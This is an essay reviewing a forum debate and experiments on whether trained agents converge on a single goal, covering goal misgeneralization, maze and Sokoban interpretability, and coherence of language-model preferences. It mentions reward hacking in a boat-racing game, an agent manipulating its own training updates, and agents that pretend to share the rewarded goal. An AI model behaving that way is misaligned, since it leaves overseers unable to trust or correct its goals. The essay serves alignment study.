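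The critic's reply gives the clearest example of the difference in the thread. Animals eat, drink, flee and look after their young, and all these goals correlate with genetic fitness. If an animal that pursued fitness itself learned that it could clone itself, it would change its behavior at once, while one that cared about food and offspring would carry on as before. Until then, the two would have behaved alike. Ruthenis therefore needs some reason to think that training produces agents like the first animal, and success in unfamiliar games isn't such a reason unless the games include cases where the two kinds would act differently.

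### The boat that makes donuts

Ruthenis's most interesting reason for tying the planner to R concerns how the planner improves. The example is based on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to circle in a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Ruthenis imagines a version that rewards only winning. Suppose the AI has a habit of steering the boat in a tight circle, or donut, before it finishes, and even values artful donuts. When it wins, training strengthens everything it did on the way, including the donut. But an artful donut earns no more reward than a clumsy one, and a shorter donut lets the AI win sooner. Over many races, the AI gets better at racing and its donuts shrink.

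The same should go for the heuristic generator. Training strengthens it when the boat has used it to find ways of winning, not to design prettier donuts. The result is a powerful general planner that the agent uses only for winning, or for something close to it. As the planner gets stronger, a small gap between the agent's goal and the rewarded one does more damage. So either training narrows the gap, or the agent stops improving and never becomes an AGI. Ruthenis makes an exception for agents sophisticated enough to pretend.

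Ruthenis saw two ways for the boat to get better at donuts. It could manipulate its own training by racing hard only after a good donut, so that training strengthened its donuts along with its racing. Or it could practice within a single race, without changing its weights. Ruthenis thought that either would require an already very advanced generator. The second was a crux, because if models can quickly learn to improve within an episode at things that training doesn't reward, Ruthenis would have to rethink the whole account of value formation, "likely in favour of mainline shard-theory views".

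The critic doubted that training could produce an AGI if no learning happened until the reward at the end. A baby who reaches for a bottle and misses will correct its aim on the next try, long before it gets any milk. Some standard algorithms also learn before the reward arrives. In temporal-difference learning, an agent revises its estimate of future reward at each step by comparing it with the reward and the new estimate one step later. Networks with some form of memory had also learned to learn within an episode, sometimes without being specially trained to do so. Ruthenis was unfamiliar with the role of temporal-difference learning and said that they probably wouldn't settle the matter until Ruthenis had read up on it.

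Even without those complications, the donut is a convenient example for Ruthenis because donuts waste time. By contrast, a boat that loves speed or overtaking gets better at what it loves with every race it wins. The critic thought this was the most likely case, since a goal that differs from R can still correlate with it closely enough for the same training to serve both. Ruthenis could accept that, having come to defend the claim that agents end up with goals *close* to the rewarded one. But a boat that loves overtaking might behave very badly in a race it was already leading.

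### The cost of planning, and whether shards merge

DragonGod, whose side of the conversation appears in *All of DragonGod's Comments + Replies*, raised a more practical doubt. Choosing every action by explicit optimization takes far more computation than following learned habits, so an agent that did this would compete poorly in a rich environment. Training can use much more computation than the trained agent can.

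Ruthenis answered that an agent can plan at a high level and leave the details to habit. You may decide to make coffee as part of a larger plan without planning each movement of your hand. This deals with the objection, since a wrapper-mind only needs to choose habits that serve its goal. DragonGod agreed that people work this way, but pointed out that a person still isn't a single optimizer with a single objective. Ruthenis agreed, saying that humans have the machinery of a wrapper-mind and can act like one for a while, say to earn a first million dollars, but keep switching targets and partly value doing so. This describes people well, but it also sounds much like the critic's picture, in which changing motives take turns using a general planner.

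In the remaining route to a wrapper-mind, described in *Value Formation*, an agent merges its own shards into a single goal. A commenter on that essay found the case for this weak, even granting the mathematical arguments that an agent's preferences ought to be consistent. The commenter suggested that someone may adopt utilitarianism as a kind of attire while still making nearly all their decisions from the same situational habits, and would feel anxious at the thought of really losing their other values. Ruthenis's critic under the later post similarly argued that an agent that endorses many overlapping goals, with no complete ranking of outcomes among them, has reason not to rebuild itself around one.

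Richard Ngo, in *ricraz's Shortform*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from utilitarians. He thinks that ordinary moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into a part of the mind that plans single-mindedly for utilitarian ends. He thinks the reason to talk about shards is that they allow for a gradual range from simple heuristics to full agents, and that shard theory's advocates neglect this because they are so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximizer. Both views can be true of people, since some utilitarians donate a kidney and others mostly talk about utilitarianism, but neither view establishes how far shards would merge in an AI.

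### What Ruthenis conceded

Late in their exchange, the critic listed four ways Ruthenis's position seemed to have changed. It was now more about how agents behave in training than how they are built. Ruthenis now accepted that an agent might stop improving before its goal came close to the rewarded one. The position concerned the natural goal behind a reward function, such as winning the race, rather than the function itself. It also covered only training in which the end-of-episode reward is the sole source of updates. The critic was "somewhat skeptical" of most of this narrower position but did not disagree with it very much. Ruthenis agreed that the last change was real, having not considered other kinds of training when writing the post, but still maintained that certain behavior at a given level of ability could come only from certain internal structures.

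Another commenter asked whether Ruthenis meant that varied training is one effect that pushes toward wrapper-minds, that it is probably not the only effect at work, and that people should be aware of it. "Yes, absolutely," Ruthenis replied, and wondered whether they had been talking past each other. Ruthenis also denied predicting agents that seek the reward signal for its own sake. The example was a real experiment in which an agent trained to find cheese had learned to pursue something that merely correlated with cheese. Ruthenis claimed that better training would bring such an agent closer to wanting cheese itself, until it could work out what to look for even in a labyrinth with an alien geometry and alien cheese.

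## What experiments on trained networks show

### Whether varied training removes proxy goals

Ruthenis's cheese example comes from an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a network to solve mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the network still went to the corner. It could find its way through mazes it had never seen, but it went to the wrong place, a failure they call goal misgeneralization.

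A program drew new walls for each training maze. This variety taught the network to navigate but couldn't teach it to prefer cheese to the corner, because the cheese was always in the corner. Ruthenis's argument requires variety in which pursuing the proxy sometimes reduces the agent's reward.

Langosco and colleagues tested how much the coin's position must vary during training for an agent to learn to pursue the coin in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach it. When the coin was always at the far right, the agent learned to run right and generally ignored coins that the researchers put elsewhere. This failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and rarer still with more randomness. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with training coins spread over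 the last fifth of each level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

These results favor Ruthenis, but the maze results support him less. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a square region in the upper right, and enlarged that region from one training run to the next. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised, because heading for the corner was by then an imperfect strategy even in training.

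In another version the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not established whether color or shape mattered. "Pursue R" is therefore ambiguous here, and training on more yellow lines would not have resolved the ambiguity.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of variety more carefully. They call a level "distinguishing" if it lets an agent pursue the proxy at the expense of the real goal. They trained agents with different shares of distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested them only on distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, stopped producing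 agents that followed the proxy.

| Environment | Real goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The first environment resembles the invented maze example, where the cheese was outside the corner in 5% of mazes. Judging by this result, ordinary training might well leave the corner-seeker unchanged.

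A theorem in the paper explains why. Suppose each maze gives at most one point, and a corner-seeker scores zero when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the mazes, the corner-seeker's average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some margin ε of the optimum, never exactly at it, so if α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeker's score falls within that margin. The theorem shows only that training could produce a corner-seeker; whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

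This makes "sufficient variety" much less vague. Ruthenis argued that in a varied enough world every proxy diverges from R somewhere, but that isn't enough unless the average loss from the divergence exceeds the error that training leaves behind. A complicated world could contain many proxies that each fail too rarely to meet that condition.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training agents to keep their worst-case regret low. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score minus the agent's own score. If the cheese is out of the corner in 1% of mazes, the corner-seeker loses only about a hundredth of a point on average, but its regret in one of those mazes is a full point, however rare such mazes are. The researchers prove in a second theorem that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mix of the available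 levels.

In practice, an automated adversary searches for levels with high regret and adds them to training. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and was given the exact best score for each, still worked well when only one in 100,000 were. Weaker versions failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. In the keys-and-chests environment, the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best score from past attempts.

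This is good evidence for part of Ruthenis's case. Training can stop an agent from pursuing a proxy if some process searches for situations where the proxy fails. But the method works only if developers can train the agent in those situations with a correct reward, and the paper acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in those unusual situations. The experiments also test only behavior, so they can't distinguish one explicit goal from several shards that together produce the same behavior.

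### One goal or several

In a study supervised by Turner, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of these networks, which Langosco's team had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was near the corner, a few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line.

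The researchers concluded that the network has several goals and that which one it pursues depends on context, as shard theory predicts. But an agent with one fixed goal could produce similar numbers if that goal gave some value to cheese and some to the corner, and subtracted some for the distance walked. The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain this way, because straight-line distance doesn't change how far the network must walk, yet it helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers cheese-seeking, much as being near the pizza shop triggers pizza-seeking in Turner's story.

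The evidence for the straight-line effect is weaker than it first looks, because the effect vanished or reversed in four of the thirteen networks the researchers checked. Each network was trained with a different size of cheese region. The distance from the cheese to the corner was a more consistent predictor and mattered in all thirteen. These included a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a fifteen-by-fifteen region, so varying the cheese's position more widely does not seem to have removed the pull toward the corner. These results are correlations, each based on about 550 mazes.

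About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers computed from the picture of the maze. The researchers found eleven that track the position of the cheese and replaced the numbers in them with those computed from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

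Setting just one of 32,768 numbers to a high value was often enough to draw the network toward a chosen spot, but this did not work for every spot. Moving the cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

They could also weaken cheese-seeking and strengthen corner-seeking with separate edits, and making both edits at once produced both effects. That looks more like two influences than one goal. This is mixed news for someone who hopes to align an AI by finding its goal and replacing it, because the behavior was partly steerable but the goal was not stored in any single place.

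Langosco and colleagues had found another kind of split in CoinRun, between the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The actor had learned to run right rather than to reach the wall that the critic had come to value.

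Ruthenis can accept most of this, since "In Defense of Wrapper-Minds" grants that simple environments produce bundles of heuristics. The maze network had 3.5 million weights and was good at one task. Ruthenis argues that the pressure toward a single goal becomes strong only once an agent has general-purpose search, so networks that plan are a better test of the argument.

A network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes into place, learned to plan its moves. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from reward alone, without a built-in planning procedure. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found an internal plan that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead and helps cause them. They also found that the network sometimes paces in circles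 at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training encourages this.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed that changing the network's plan changes what it does. They describe its method as much like searching forward from the start and backward from the goal at the same time. The planning appeared during training together with an ability to benefit from extra thinking time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a more detailed account of the planning mechanism, reports a 4.7% gain in solve rate when the network sees the opening position ten times before it moves.

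This supports an important step in *Value Formation*, that gradient descent can build a planner nobody designed because planning earns reward. But every Sokoban level has the same objective, so this planner had only one goal. The experiments do not show whether it could serve another goal, or what would determine its choice among several. The maze network has competing goals but no demonstrated planner, so researchers would need a network with both to test whether shards can go on sharing a planner, as Ruthenis's main critic expected.

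### Whether language models become more unified

Language models are far more capable than either network, and two studies seem to disagree about them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered models choices across many scenarios and checked whether the answers fit a consistent utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot have such a function. They also checked whether preferences over gambles follow the standard formula, in which a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. For example, a gamble with equal chances of utility 10 and utility 0 should have utility 5.

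Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and they read this as a sign of emerging value systems. Ruthenis would expect this trend. But a model can have consistent preferences without being a wrapper-mind, just as a person can rank holidays consistently without organizing their life around them. Stated preferences also don't establish what a model will pursue during a long task.

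Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail when they carry out tasks. Imagine two delivery robots that keep missing the right house. One always delivers next door, and the other goes to a different wrong house every time. The first robot's error is mostly bias, and the second's is mostly variance. The researchers ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and calculated what they call error-incoherence:

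error-incoherence = error from variance ÷ total error

A model that competently pursued the wrong goal should score low on incoherence, because it would tend to fail in the same way each time. In every task and frontier model the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent as the model spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and the researchers concluded that scale alone is unlikely to get rid of incoherence.

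This counts against the idea that the tested models already act as wrapper-minds, but error-incoherence is a limited measure of unity. Suppose a model's error consists of 6 units of bias and 4 of variance, and a better model cuts the bias to 1 while the variance stays at 4. The total error falls from 10 to 5, but error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.8 because the better model makes fewer systematic mistakes. Random failure is also compatible with having a single goal. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning will still blunder unpredictably in a long, complicated game.

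The two studies can both be right. One examined how consistently models choose between outcomes, and the other examined repeated attempts at a task. A model might rank outcomes consistently and still stray from its goal after an hour of work. Its behavior during the task matters more to the argument about wrapper-minds, because a wrapper is supposed to direct every skill toward the goal throughout.

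*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* helps explain why behavior is poor evidence about motives. Mallen and Shlegeris treat an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, each active in certain contexts. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces does well in training, and loses influence if that behavior does badly. Different motives can do equally well in training, as Ruthenis's critic also argued, so the result depends partly on which patterns the network was likely to form in the first place.

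A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out an important factor, how an AI's motives change when it reflects on them. In *Value Formation*, shards merge during this reflection. The model therefore weakens the claim that training selects for R-pursuers, but it provides little evidence about whether a reflective agent would later unify its own goals.

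### Whether current models are the right evidence

Ruthenis's 2023 LessWrong post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* gives a general reply to findings like these. Ruthenis agrees that language models may well be sets of shards that react to whatever comes up, with no hidden planner behind them, but takes this as evidence that they are not AGI. The arguments about dangerous agents concern systems that can model the world and steer it as humans do. Ruthenis compares studying current models to studying gorillas' brains, which wouldn't teach you much about how to win a debate on moral philosophy with a human.

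On this view, the limits that make current models safe also restrict what they can do, and removing those limits will also remove the safety. Ruthenis expected that language models a thousand times larger would still have no real agency and not invent whole new fields of science by themselves. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, Ruthenis still thought that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI.

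Several commenters thought "nearly no data" was an exaggeration. One argued that carefully designed experiments on current models could reveal a lot about later ones, even if the ordinary behavior of chatbots did not. The commenter also pointed out that a language model might do very powerful work while reasoning in text that people can read, with little planning hidden inside the network. Ruthenis conceded that the title might be inaccurate, but stood by the main point that the limits of today's models need not apply to an AGI.

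*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful. If current systems behave well in new situations because of a tangle of strange drives, stronger systems might behave well for the same reason. Both this prediction and the prediction that the tangle will collapse into a single goal are extrapolations.

If current models are poor evidence, as Ruthenis argues in reply, then the growing coherence in *Utility Engineering* can't count in favor of wrapper-minds either. That leaves humans as the only known example of the right kind of system, and Ruthenis agrees that humans are not wrapper-minds. The reply also doesn't rule out all evidence from current networks. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* claims that gradient descent, which trained all these networks, moves agents toward the wrapper design however far they get. If so, some movement should be visible in agents well short of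 AGI. The CoinRun results do show movement toward the rewarded goal, but there is much less sign of movement toward having only one goal.

Asked what would change this view, Ruthenis described a test. An AI is writing software when it runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. It recognizes the problem, develops new theory to solve it, deals with any further problems that come up, and finishes with a working program. Ruthenis would count it as significant evidence against the theory if AIs did this routinely and in most fields, using something like current methods and without losing the properties that make language models safe.

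A commenter objected that very few people could pass such a test unaided, although the theory is supposed to describe ordinary human thought. The commenter suggested comparing brain scans of people doing the different parts of the task, to see whether all the parts rely on one general process. Ruthenis thought something like this might work.

AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which makes the first half of the test seem much less remote. This may not persuade everyone who shares Ruthenis's doubts. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, another forum essay skeptical of language models, argues that they could automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent, because proving or disproving a well-posed statement doesn't necessarily require new ideas. That may be true, but the theory can't be tested if every new achievement is judged afterwards not to have needed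 general intelligence.

The second half of Ruthenis's test, about safety, also bears only indirectly on wrapper-minds, because an agent with many changing motives could be dangerous too. A more direct test would examine what sets the targets for planning in an AI that met the capability standard. If different motives still set those targets in different contexts, and further varied training did not reduce the number of motives, that would count against Ruthenis's argument even if the AI were unsafe.
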